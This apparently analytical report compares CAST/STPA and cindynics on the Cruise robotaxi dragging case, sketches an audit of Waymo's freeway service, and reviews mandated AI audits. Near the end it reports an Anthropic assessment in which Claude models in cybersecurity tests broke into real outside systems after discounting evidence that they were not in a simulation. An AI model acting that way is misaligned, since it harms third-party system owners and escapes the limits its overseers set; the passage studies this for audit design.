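An ordinary STPA could also produce SC-2, because the remote staff and their feedback belong in any control diagram of a driverless car. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. But a written constraint may not have been enough. Cruise already had a playbook for serious accidents, and at least one employee said that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice, which would have revealed this problem earlier.

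An analyst would have identified SC-3 and SC-4 only by including managers and regulators in the system. A team of software engineers might well have left out both groups, since the handbook advises drawing the boundary around what the designers can control. A diagram with the wider boundary leads directly to the question "What if the regulator's information is incomplete?"

The best evidence for SC-4 is the difference in how the two main regulators obtained the video. NHTSA asked for its own copy on the first day and got it less than three hours after its briefing ended. It discovered from that copy that Cruise's reports had left out details (SFist, 2024). The DMV asked a week later and received the full video on 13 October. SC-4 also requires a written account because a recording is not sufficient by itself. The dragging was visible in only one of the video's nine camera views, and a Cruise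 vice-president who watched the video with the mayor's office did not notice the dragging.

CAST assumes good faith, which leads to remedies such as better training and clearer responsibilities, much like those Quinn Emanuel recommended. Cruise's later admission suggests that a reporting system can't safely assume good faith. A regulator with its own copy of the recorded data can catch omissions, intentional or not.

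Even a broad STPA might not have explained why Cruise's staff didn't mention the car's movement in the briefings. Notes from Cruise's meeting to prepare for NHTSA show that its deputy general counsel considered the movement the "biggest issue" and expected to have to explain it. Less than two hours later, the NHTSA briefing ended without anyone from Cruise mentioning it. The control diagram shows that this feedback was missing, but STPA's standard list of causes gives an analyst little help in predicting that people who knew the most important fact would wait for somebody else to ask about it.

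## The Cruise collision analysed with cindynics, and the methods compared

To explain Cruise's silence in the briefings, a cindynic analyst would start by comparing what Cruise's staff and the people they briefed each thought the company had to disclose. Like the CAST, this analysis is an illustration based on the public record.

The cindynic analysis covers the period from June 2023, when San Francisco's fire chief was complaining publicly about robotaxis, to 3 November, when Cruise finally gave NHTSA a full written account. An analysis limited to the night of the accident would leave out the quarrel over expansion, which had already soured relations between Cruise and the city. In his preface to the ISTE book, Lannoy says an advantage of cindynics is that it can cover a stretch of time, whereas ordinary risk analysis describes a single moment.

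The six actors are Cruise's engineers, its leadership and lawyers, its parent General Motors, the state regulators (the DMV and the CPUC), San Francisco's emergency services, and road users, including the injured woman and the Nissan's driver. The analysis leaves out NHTSA because a seventh actor would raise the number of comparisons from 75 to 105, but NHTSA's dealings with Cruise are still evidence of what Cruise's lawyers believed.

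### What the record shows about each actor

A cell in the grid has an entry only if a filing, a public statement or the investigation supports it. For values, the record must also show something the actor would not give up. Cruise's stated mission, to make transport cleaner, safer and more accessible, does not qualify because it doesn't show what Cruise would have sacrificed for it.

| Actor | Data | Models | Goals | Rules | Values |
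|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's engineers | By 3.45 am, that the car had moved with the woman under it | After a minor collision, a car should get out of traffic | Find a quick fix | Play the video, then answer questions | |
| Cruise's leadership and lawyers | Several knew of the dragging by 7 am | The Nissan caused the accident | Expand; clear Cruise's name | Report that a crash happened; answer what regulators ask | |
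| General Motors | | Self-driving electric cars can save lives | Start the service as soon as possible | Safety sets the pace | |
| State regulators | No account of the dragging from Cruise on 3 October | Cruise's other cars may have the same defect | Judge whether the cars are safe | Companies must volunteer important facts | |
| Emergency services | 55 reports of interference by August | The cars are not ready | Reach emergencies without obstruction | Keep a car still if someone is under it | Crews' attention belongs to the emergency |
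| Road users | News reports that the car had stopped at once | | | Drivers yield to pedestrians; pedestrians obey signals | |

The evidence is strongest for the two groups inside Cruise, because they left hundreds of messages. It is weaker for the regulators, whom Quinn Emanuel did not interview. Apart from the DMV's suspension order and the CPUC's sworn statements, the evidence of their views comes mostly from what Cruise employees remembered or wrote down.

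General Motors' row needs the most caution. In its annual report, the company gave Cruise the goal of delivering its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric". Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) describes the chief executive's vision of turning a twentieth-century "metal bender" into a transport company of the future. The investigators credit GM with pressing Cruise to tell NHTSA about the dragging, but GM was one of their clients. They don't make clear when GM learned of the dragging, which is probably the most useful thing to know about its part in the affair.

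The row for road users is the emptiest. The police cited both the Nissan's driver and the woman for breaking traffic law, but the investigation does not cover what she expected the cars around her to do. The entry under data comes from Cruise's press staff, who told reporters that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. They were still saying so on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior members of the team knew it was false.

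Eight of the 30 cells are empty, and this matters more than it may seem because a comparison needs an entry for both actors. Five actors have entries for data, which makes 10 pairs. The same is true of models and goals. All six have entries for rules, which makes 15 pairs, but only one has an entry for values. The number of possible comparisons is therefore

$$10 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 0 = 45$$

out of 75. Values are the dimension on which cindynics goes furthest beyond STPA, and here they produced nothing to compare. The investigators had asked who knew what and when, which was what their clients needed to know. Filling the last column would take new interviews.

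### Six dissonances

Most of the 45 comparisons turn up harmless differences. Six have a believable route to a loss.

**What counted as full disclosure.** On 16 October an official of the California Highway Patrol, which attended the DMV's briefings, told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to report things even if nobody asked. Cruise's lawyers took a narrower view. When an employee asked after the suspension why the first report to NHTSA had left out the dragging, one of the lawyers drafted a reply saying the report was meant to notify the agency that a crash had occurred. The vice-president who dealt with the DMV concluded that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

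California's rules made this difference more dangerous. The DMV's collision form has a section for describing the accident, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. Cruise therefore did not file one, and the DMV had to depend on a briefing over a bad internet connection. If Cruise read the rule correctly, a company had to give the DMV a fuller written account of a crash during testing than of one in commercial service. The CAST analysis did not find this gap, although closing it would be fairly simple.

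Some of the evidence for an honest difference over rules is self-serving, since the lawyer wrote that reply after Cruise was already in trouble. There is also evidence against it in a message that Cruise's deputy general counsel sent just after the DMV briefing, transcribed by Luu, who writes about technology companies and published detailed notes on the investigation. The counsel wrote that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Someone who thought the video had informed the regulators would have had no reason to worry. The two sides did differ about the rule, but that does not explain all of the silence, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation. An analyst who fills in a grid from what people say about their duties can easily mistake an excuse for a sincere belief.

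**The meaning of "minimal risk condition".** California's regulations define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition". Cruise's engineers used the term for the manoeuvre that dragged the woman. Two Cruise employees recalled that the engineer who played the video told the DMV that the car had gone into a minimal risk condition, though the meeting notes do not mention it. If he said this, he was describing the dragging, but the officials probably found it reassuring. Cruise used the phrase again in its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, which mentioned the pull-over but not the woman underneath. The phrase did not mislead the city's officials, who had seen a working video.

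Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer took the accident mainly as evidence about human drivers, while its engineers took it as evidence about Cruise's cars. At 6.25 am on 3 October, the operating officer told other leaders that the car had moved one or two lengths after the collision. Vogt responded by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. The operating officer suspected that it would never have hit the pedestrian. By lunchtime the engineers were asking whether to ground the fleet. More data would not have settled the disagreement, because by then both groups knew that the car had dragged her. Three weeks later, Vogt was still asking the DMV's director whether he wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident".

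**How fast to expand.** According to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, Cruise and its rival Waymo wanted to run unlimited numbers of cars across the whole city, day and night. On 10 August, after more than six hours of public comment (American Police Beat, 2023), the CPUC voted to let both companies charge for rides at all hours. The San Francisco City Attorney (2023) asked the commission to pause its decision, which set no limit on the area, the hours or the size of the fleets. Local officials had limited authority over the cars, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023).

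Within two weeks of the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency, and a passenger went to hospital. Hetzner (2023), in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*, reports that Cruise then agreed to halve its fleet in the city. But Cruise still planned to expand. On the morning after the October accident, the DMV's director met with Cruise at its offices, as already scheduled, to discuss a larger fleet. Cruise was still asking about its expansion request on 23 October, the day before the DMV suspended its permits.

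This gave Cruise's staff a reason not to dwell on the dragging, though no published message shows that anyone kept quiet for that reason. The dispute had also made them suspicious of the city. A senior vice-president wrote that one official at the city's transport agency was "only capable of looking for fault on us". Staff feared that the agency would leak the video, but they showed it anyway.

**The fire department and Cruise disagreed about whether Cruise's cars had obstructed first responders.** In June 2023 the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, counted 39 incidents that year in which Cruise or Waymo cars had blocked first responders, according to SFist (2023). By August the fire department had reported 55 cases of interference. A video from the scene of a mass shooting in June recorded somebody shouting that a Cruise car was blocking emergency vehicles. Cruise insisted that the car had behaved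 properly, and SFist called the claim of interference technically unproven.

The fire department's figures cannot settle the argument, because they combine two companies and cannot be turned into a rate without the distance the cars drove. Mission Local (2023) found that the vast majority of the reports dated from May or later, when the companies were increasing their activity. Firefighters may also have become more willing to file reports, since by June the department had renamed its "Unusual Occurrence" reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The city complained that the CPUC had not required Cruise to track or report such incidents. The likely loss from such incidents is a patient waiting too long for an ambulance, which has little to do with the dragging.

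**When a car should stay where it is.** In effect, first responders wanted a stopped car moved if it blocked their way but kept still if a pedestrian was trapped under it. On 7 August, eight weeks before the accident, officials from San Francisco's fire, police and transport departments presented *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) at a CPUC conference. It had a section on how quickly companies should clear cars that block first responders. On 2 October, first responders repeatedly told Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. Cruise's engineers had designed the pull-over to take a car out of traffic after a collision, so it was much better suited to a blocked street than to a trapped pedestrian.

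A former executive in the industry told Luu that companies treat pull-overs as "magic pixie dust" that makes their cars safe. An analyst could have questioned this in August by asking a firefighter when a car should not move. This is the most useful of the six because the answer leads towards the design that injured the woman. An analyst can still only infer that complaints about blocked streets influenced the design, and can't use the grid to find out how the software misjudged where she was.

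The choice of actors also hid a dissonance over data. Koopman points out that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging hours before the crisis team did, although the investigation never established exactly what they saw, according to Fortune (2024). The contractors are not among the six actors, so the grid starts with the engineer's discovery at 3.45 am. The CAST analysis included them because they could order the car to stay put.

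### Cruise and the ten systemic deficits

Quinn Emanuel gives five reasons for Cruise's failings: poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fundamental misunderstanding of its duty to be open with the government and the public. The table compares the investigators' findings with the ten systemic deficits.

| Systemic deficit | Closest finding | Fit |
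|---|---|---|
| Belief in infallibility | A prepared answer for NHTSA said that Cruise had identified no fault in the car's response | Partial, since engineers wanted to discuss grounding the fleet |
| Oversimplifying | Leaders fixed on the Nissan, and staff let the video "speak for itself" | Good |
| Failure to communicate | Some staff learned of the dragging by watching the video alongside officials | Good |
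| Inward-looking attitude | "Us versus them" | Good |
| Production ahead of safety | Leaders kept the fleet running | Unclear, since the firm did not examine safety processes |
| Diluted responsibility | "No captain of the ship", and over 200 people in and out of an online crisis room | Good |
| Not learning from experience | Leaders closed the crisis room within a day | Partial |
| No cindynic procedure | None | True by definition |
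| Too little knowledge of the risks | Lawyers misread a reporting rule | Poor, since this was ignorance of a rule |
| Not preparing for a crisis | Staff abandoned the playbook | Good |

Five of the ten deficits fit well, but they are so broad that an investigator could probably find several of them in any large company that had just handled an accident badly.

Some of the findings do not fit the list. "Poor leadership" could go under almost any heading. It was also a convenient finding, because much of Cruise's senior leadership had already left when the company published the report. The misunderstanding of Cruise's duties has no heading, although the five-dimension grid handles it well as a deficit in rules, measured against NHTSA's written instructions. The list also omits deliberate concealment. All ten deficits describe organisations that fail to see or manage a danger, so they would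 not prompt an analyst to ask whether somebody had seen it and kept quiet.

How serious Cruise's failings look also depends on the standard used to judge them. Luu argues that the conduct the investigators condemn is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most big companies. A manager who judged Cruise by the industry's standard might see no deficit in disclosure, but the deficit was serious for a company whose product can kill people. The former executive whom Luu consulted adds that companies get good at handling incidents by dealing with many small ones. Cruise could have gained that practice from its disputes with the fire department, if the two had worked out together what happened each time.

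### The two analyses side by side

| | CAST | Cindynics |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Found: the software placed the woman beside the car, and the design allowed the car to move | Not found, though one dissonance raises the question of when a car should stay still |
| Organisational cause | Nobody was in charge of disclosure, and what the remote staff saw did not reach managers | Cruise and regulators had different rules for disclosure, and leaders and engineers drew different lessons from the accident |
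| Actors without a control link | Included only if the analyst widens the diagram | Emergency services and road users included from the start, with little evidence about road users |
| Evidence | Vehicle data, internal messages and interviews | The same messages and interviews, plus press reports and public statements; almost nothing on values |
| Corrective action | Keep the car still until someone has checked under it; give every regulator the recording and a written account | Agree on what companies must volunteer; require a written account for cars in commercial service; keep a shared log of blocked emergency vehicles |
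| Knowable before the collision | The dangerous pull-over, from the design | Two dissonances from public statements, three by asking the people concerned, one only afterwards |
| Effort | Five controllers, each with commands and feedback | 30 grid entries and 75 cells to check |

CAST did better on what mattered most to the injured woman, which was keeping the car still. Its first constraint would have done this, but none of the cindynic remedies would have unless an engineer had followed up the firefighters' answer.

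Cindynics did better on relations between organisations, but its advantage before the accident is smaller than the table might suggest. Only two of the dissonances were public in August 2023: those over expansion and over blocked fire engines. These were the least connected to the injury. To find the others, an analyst would have needed to interview Cruise's lawyers and engineers, the regulators and the firefighters.

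The last row leaves out most of the work, because both analyses depend on Quinn Emanuel's investigation. Without it, an analyst would have had to do much of the investigating before filling in either a control structure or a grid.

AcciMap and FMEA would each have covered a different part of the case. These entries are predictions, not the results of full analyses.

| Method | What it would probably find | What it would probably miss |
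|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Links from the CPUC's vote and Cruise's expansion plans to the decision to keep driving | That Cruise and the regulators understood disclosure differently |
| FMEA | The mislabelled map, the hidden pedestrian and the wrong side of impact | The briefings, and everything else outside the car |

FMEA might have been the quickest way to find the technical cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* names a single component, the collision detection subsystem, and an engineer listing the ways it could fail might well include "reports a side impact when the impact was frontal". But the engineer would have to count a wrong estimate as a failure, because Exponent found nothing broken.

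### Whether cindynics adds anything to CAST

A defender of CAST can object, largely correctly, that a good CAST would find all six dissonances anyway. Regulators control Cruise through permits, a link that any wide control structure contains, and their different ideas about disclosure concern the feedback on that link. A phrase that engineers and officials understand differently is misunderstood feedback. The disagreement over what the accident meant is a difference between process models, which the CAST analysis already covered in its criticism of Vogt's "edge case" label. CAST analysts also look for conflicting goals, such as those in the dispute over expansion and the question of when a car should move.

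A CAST analyst could have examined even the dispute over blocked fire engines. The city had no direct control over Cruise, but its fire chief gave evidence to the CPUC, which did. An analyst who drew an arrow for that evidence in the control diagram would have had reason to ask whether the commission trusted the figures. A CAST analyst could therefore have used every fact that cindynics gives access to.

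But a method can permit a finding without making it likely. A careful engineer already knows everything in STPA's four types of unsafe control action, but engineers use them because people overlook things when nobody makes them check. *A Framework to Train Future Investigators* added the four types to CAST for the same reason. Anyone who accepts that addition can hardly reject another set of prompts just because a good analyst would not need it.

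The value of the extra prompts depends on how often they work and how long they take. As an invented example, suppose that a CAST analyst has a 60% chance of noticing each of the six dissonances, and that using the grid raises this to 80%. The expected number of findings rises from 3.6 to 4.8. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all six rises from $0.6^6$, or about 5%, to $0.8^6$, or about 26%. At ten minutes a cell, the 75 cells take 12.5 hours, so each additional finding takes about ten hours. Ten hours of work would have been a small burden compared with a recall and the loss of Cruise's permits. But if the grid raised the chance only from 60% to 62%, each additional finding would take about 100 hours, and the analyst would do better to spend the time on more interviews.

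Nobody has measured these chances, and the Cruise case is not enough to estimate them. The cindynic analysis found the gap in the DMV's collision form, which the CAST analysis missed, and the city's disputes with Cruise, which the CAST analysis barely mentioned. This difference may not be due to the grid, because the same author did both analyses and did the CAST first, so the cindynic analysis started with a better knowledge of the facts. A second CAST might also have found the gap in the form.

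Hindsight helped both methods, but it probably helped the cindynic analysis more. An STPA could very probably have identified the dangerous pull-over without it. A cindynic analyst in August 2023 would have had up to 75 comparisons and no accident to show which ones mattered. The differing ideas about disclosure might have seemed a minor legal point compared with the public row over fire engines.

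The case probably also favours cindynics. It became famous because Cruise and its regulators disagreed about what Cruise had told them, and a method that compares actors is likely to do well on such a disagreement. Cindynics might have added very little if Cruise had reported the dragging on the first morning.

On this evidence, an analyst with time for only one method should choose CAST, because it showed why the car dragged the woman. The most useful addition from cindynics would have been to ask Cruise's lawyers and the DMV separately, before any accident, what Cruise would have to disclose unprompted after a crash. Two interviews would have been enough for this, without a 75-cell grid.

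## Auditing a deployment before anyone is harmed

In hindsight, someone should have asked Cruise's lawyers and the DMV the same question about disclosure. An auditor working before an accident has to find such questions among dozens of candidates, then turn the answers into something a manager or engineer can fix. Cindynics suits the first task better and STPA the second. The procedure below combines them, though nobody has tested the combination. It uses the cindynic grid to find differences between actors, then STPA to work out whether those differences could hurt anybody.

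### Six steps

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose actors | Lists everyone who controls the deployment, works with it or bears its effects, including people with no power over it | Cindynics; Ulrich's questions |
| 2. Collect evidence | Records stated and practised goals, rules and values separately | CAST and cindynics both look at practice; the separate entries are new |
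| 3. Fill the grid | Gives each actor a row and leaves a cell empty if there is no evidence | Cindynics |
| 4. Filter | Keeps a difference only if it can change a command, its feedback or the definition of a loss | New |
| 5. Write scenarios | Passes what is left into STPA | STPA; the handover from the grid is new |
| 6. Assign | Gives each finding an owner and a recheck date | Common practice in audits generally |

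Analysts have got the first step wrong before, so it needs a check. Mylius's table of losses has a column for whoever suffers each one, and an auditor can use that column to find people missing from the list of actors. It also helps to ask every interviewee who else has to deal with the problem when something goes wrong. Asking this about the anti-theft device might have led analysts to the ferry operator. The auditor can stop adding actors once two interviews in a row produce no new names.

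In the second step, the stated entries come from documents, and the practised entries come from logs, observation and accounts of particular events. "What happened the last time an alert went off?" is a better question than "What do you do when an alert goes off?", because people tend to answer the second with the official procedure. A hospital's grid might show that the stated rule is to assess every alert, but the practised rule is to silence the third alert in an hour. Language models that simulate stakeholders, like those of Yadav and colleagues, could help draft questions, but their answers do not belong in the grid.

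Step four filters the cells because most are harmless. In the example of the benefits agency, the charity's advice to report every change of hours passes the filter because it alters the information that the fraud-scoring tool receives. A disagreement between two managers over whether the tool was worth its price does not pass, unless one of them starts withholding staff because of it. The third test keeps differences over what counts as a loss, which STPA's later steps would have trouble recovering. If claimants regard a month of unexplained suspension as a serious harm and the agency regards it as routine, the analysis will go wrong from the start.

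Shared beliefs that fail an outside benchmark go through the same filter.

A filter can also discard real hazards, so the auditor should keep the discarded differences, with a reason for each, and have a second person recheck some of them. Hazards may remain even if the recheck finds none. If the auditor discards 60 differences and nine are dangerous, a random sample of 15 will miss all nine about 6% of the time.

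In step five, the auditor writes each remaining difference into a sentence about control. For the Nevada hospital, the sentence might read: *the charge nurse orders fluids for a patient who cannot clear them, because the protocol gives her the decision and only the bedside nurse has seen the catheter.* The auditor then uses STPA to identify the hazard, the constraint and the link to a loss. They can use this finding without modeling the whole hospital.

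Some disagreements over values have no engineering solution and will remain after every step. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options matter about equally but nobody can measure them on the same scale. They argue that developers should not make such choices on stakeholders' behalf. An honest audit records who decided, whom they consulted and what they promised the people who lost the argument.

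Each finding needs a named owner who has the authority to change what the finding is about. It also needs a recheck date and a list of events that would move that date earlier, such as a new version of the model or a new group of users.

### Waymo's freeway service, as of July 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. A year later, California halted them. The following audit is hypothetical. Its auditor examines the service on 10 July 2026, four months before the halt, using only documents already public.

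The most informative of these is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo first filed on 17 June. In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Freeway rides began to return on 25 June. In the amended version of the report, which NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo described new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

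Waymo described the defect as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. An auditor would want to know how many of the 13 entries involved each failure, because better cameras would help only with recognition. In STPA's terms, a car that does not detect the cones has a flawed process model, while a car that detects them and drives through to avoid something else has a flawed decision rule.

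The grid below has six actors. Caltrans is California's transport department, which manages the state's freeways.

| Actor | Data | Models | Goals | Rules | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 entries into closed zones | Stated: the June changes improve recognition and response | Stated: more riders and cities | Practised: restrict freeway rides after entries, resume after changes | Stated: safety. Practised: gave up freeway rides for five weeks |
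| Caltrans | Closures, without detailed lane geometry | Stated: shared data could reduce intrusions | Stated: safer work zones | | |
| Road crews | | | | | |
| Highway Patrol | Saw a car drive through a closure | | | Stated: protocols developed with Waymo. Practised: shout at the car to stop | |
| DMV | Waymo's notices of the events | | Stated: public safety and industry growth | Stated: cars must leave emergency zones when told | |
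| Riders | One saw signs, lights and cones as the car sped up | That rider: the technology is not ready | | | That rider has mostly given up the service |

Fourteen of the 30 cells are empty, and only 20 of the 75 possible comparisons have an entry on both sides. The row for road crews is empty. Road crews are the people most likely to die if a car enters a closure at speed, yet none of these documents quotes a crew member. The audit's first result would therefore be that the auditors need to talk to them.

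Four differences pass the filter.

| Difference | What it could change | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Caltrans records a closure, but the car has to find the exact lanes | Feedback to the software | A crew moves its cones and a car treats the closed lane as open |
| Emergency officials can order cars out of an area, but road crews may not be able to | The command to stay out | A foreman sees one car enter and cannot stop the next |
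| Waymo expects the June changes to work, but earlier fixes did not hold | The command to resume rides | Rides return before anyone has shown that the changes work in real closures |
| Waymo publishes crash rates, but a crew might count every entry as a harm | The definition of a loss | Cars enter closures repeatedly without affecting the safety figures |

The first difference is easy to miss because people describe data sharing so differently. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley told Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, that transport agencies were "actively feeding data" into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026) describes a research project on doing this, with Toyota as its carmaker partner, that is due to finish in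 April 2027. According to a separate research report for Caltrans, the department's closure records lack detailed lane geometry. These accounts can all be true, because a car may receive a message that a lane is closed and still lack data on where the cones begin.

The second difference comes from new state rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave within two minutes, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The announcement does not mention road crews, so an auditor should ask whether a foreman at a night closure has any number to call. Since 1 July, under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), police have also been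 able to send the company a notice, but only after a car appears to have broken a traffic law.

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo had worked with the Highway Patrol on protocols for freeway driving. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the cars that entered a construction zone in May, told Johns that a patrol car chased them while someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The shouting is a reason to ask the officers what they expected the car to do, though it doesn't prove that the protocols were bad.

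The public record already held two warnings about the third difference. Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, even though the company had made operational changes after the April entries. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* also describes an earlier recall of cars that drove into flooded roads, a problem that a software patch had failed to fix.

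The fourth difference is in what Waymo measures. In June the company claimed a 13-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 170 million miles. A car that speeds through a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't change this figure. Riders may also count more things as losses than the company does. One told CBS News that he had expected to die, and Waymo offered him three free rides worth up to $40 each. That offer would suit an inconvenience such as a late taxi, though compensation is poor evidence of what a company values.

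An auditor could use STPA to turn the second scenario into a constraint: *after one car enters a closure, no other Waymo car may use that stretch of freeway until a person has confirmed it is safe.* The chair of Waymo's Field Safety Committee is the natural owner, because the committee already decides when to restrict freeway driving. The first recheck could be on 1 August, with another after every software release that affects construction zones.

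A month in which no car entered a closure would tell an auditor little unless Waymo also counted how many closures its cars had passed. After $n$ passes without an entry, the highest plausible entry rate is about $3/n$, by a standard approximation for rare events. After 300 such passes, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. An auditor would need about 30,000 such passes to lower that limit to one in 10,000.

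### What the audit would have caught

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and a spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101. The two statements are a fair example of the fourth difference.

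The audit would have flagged the closure. If the three cars arrived one after another, the constraint might also have kept out the second and third. Flagging the closure would have taken little insight, though, because anyone who read the recall report could have guessed that cars which entered closures in April and again in May might do so a third time. The grid added the question of who, apart from Waymo, could stop them.

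It would only partly have caught the traffic break. In the July filing, Waymo promised a better response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A careful reader might have wondered how the cars would respond to emergency vehicles elsewhere. An audit based on documents alone would probably have missed the question, but one with interviews had a good chance of raising it, because an officer asked how the Highway Patrol controls traffic would very probably have mentioned traffic breaks.

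The audit also could not have established whether the new software worked, because nothing public in July showed this and no grid could have. Nor did it have reason to consider a collision at an intersection, where a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view. An auditor is more likely to find a car that stops for an officer and then sets off too soon by asking STPA's question about commands of the wrong duration. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links the collision to one of two recalls that Waymo filed after the halt. The other is for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

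The example also has selection bias. Waymo's freeway service was chosen because a regulator halted it, and the halt also influenced the choice of documents. The same procedure might produce four equally worrying scenarios for a service that runs for ten years without trouble.

### Whether the AI system gets its own row

The Waymo grid has no row for the driving software, although much of the trouble was in that software. STPA already gives software a process model, but software less obviously has goals and values to compare with a road worker's.

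Auditors now have more to put in such a row. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution", long documents that set out what their models should aim for, which instructions take priority and what the models should refuse to do. An auditor can treat these as stated goals, rules and values, and compare them with what the model does in tests and in use. The same comparison applies to the Waymo recall, where the company intended its cars to stay out of closed lanes but the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

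Giving the system its own row can make it look like somebody who can be held responsible. A manager who chose the settings could avoid blame by saying "the AI decided", and diluted responsibility is already on the list of systemic deficits. Asking a model to describe its own values is a poor way to fill the cells, since a fluent answer may not predict what the model will do. The row is worth having if its entries come from the developer's documents and observed behaviour, and if the system is never listed as the owner of a finding.

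*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

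If the audit had no row for the model, an auditor would probably record one deficit in data, which is that the people running the tests believed the environment was sealed when it was not. The remedy would be to check the connection before each test. At the outset, the staff's belief matched the instructions to the model, so comparing the two would have revealed no mismatch. The auditor would have had to check them against the actual network to find the mistake.

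The row adds a second finding, which is that the model continued despite having access to evidence that the staff did not act on. This calls for a different remedy, such as training models to stop and ask when the evidence contradicts what they have been told, together with a monitor that can end the test. Both remedies are worth having because someone will eventually misconfigure another network.

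The grid would need one more row, for the owners of the outside systems that the models entered. They had no part in the tests and no reason to know about them, so an auditor who listed only the people with a role in testing would have left the owners out.

### Whether audits change anything

A sound audit procedure is of little use if organisations can avoid it or ignore the results. New York City has the best-known compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

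The audits are much narrower than the one described above. They mainly report impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold that American employment lawyers use as a rule of thumb. Auditors don't have to ask recruiters or applicants what they want or believe, so the city's experience provides evidence about duties to audit but not about looking for dissonances.

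*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to candidates, each less than 5% of the total. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have concluded that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it, and an outsider cannot tell which. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

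Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers that saw bad results may have then decided that the law did not apply to them and left their audits unpublished.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined New York City's enforcement of the law. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Few applicants know that software has ranked them, so an agency that relies on their complaints will receive very few.

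Audits can do better than those New York's law requires. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested three companies' face-analysis software, which had performed badly on darker-skinned women in a public audit the year before. All three companies had released improved versions, and their error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies were not chosen at random, and the first three might have improved without the audit. But the auditors needed no permission, named the companies and returned to test them again, none of which New York's law ensures.

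That approach works when an outsider can buy access to a product and test it, but it would not reveal why a charge nurse overrules a colleague. An audit of goals and rules depends on people being willing to talk, so it is easier to obstruct than a product test.

### Access, strategic answers and who pays

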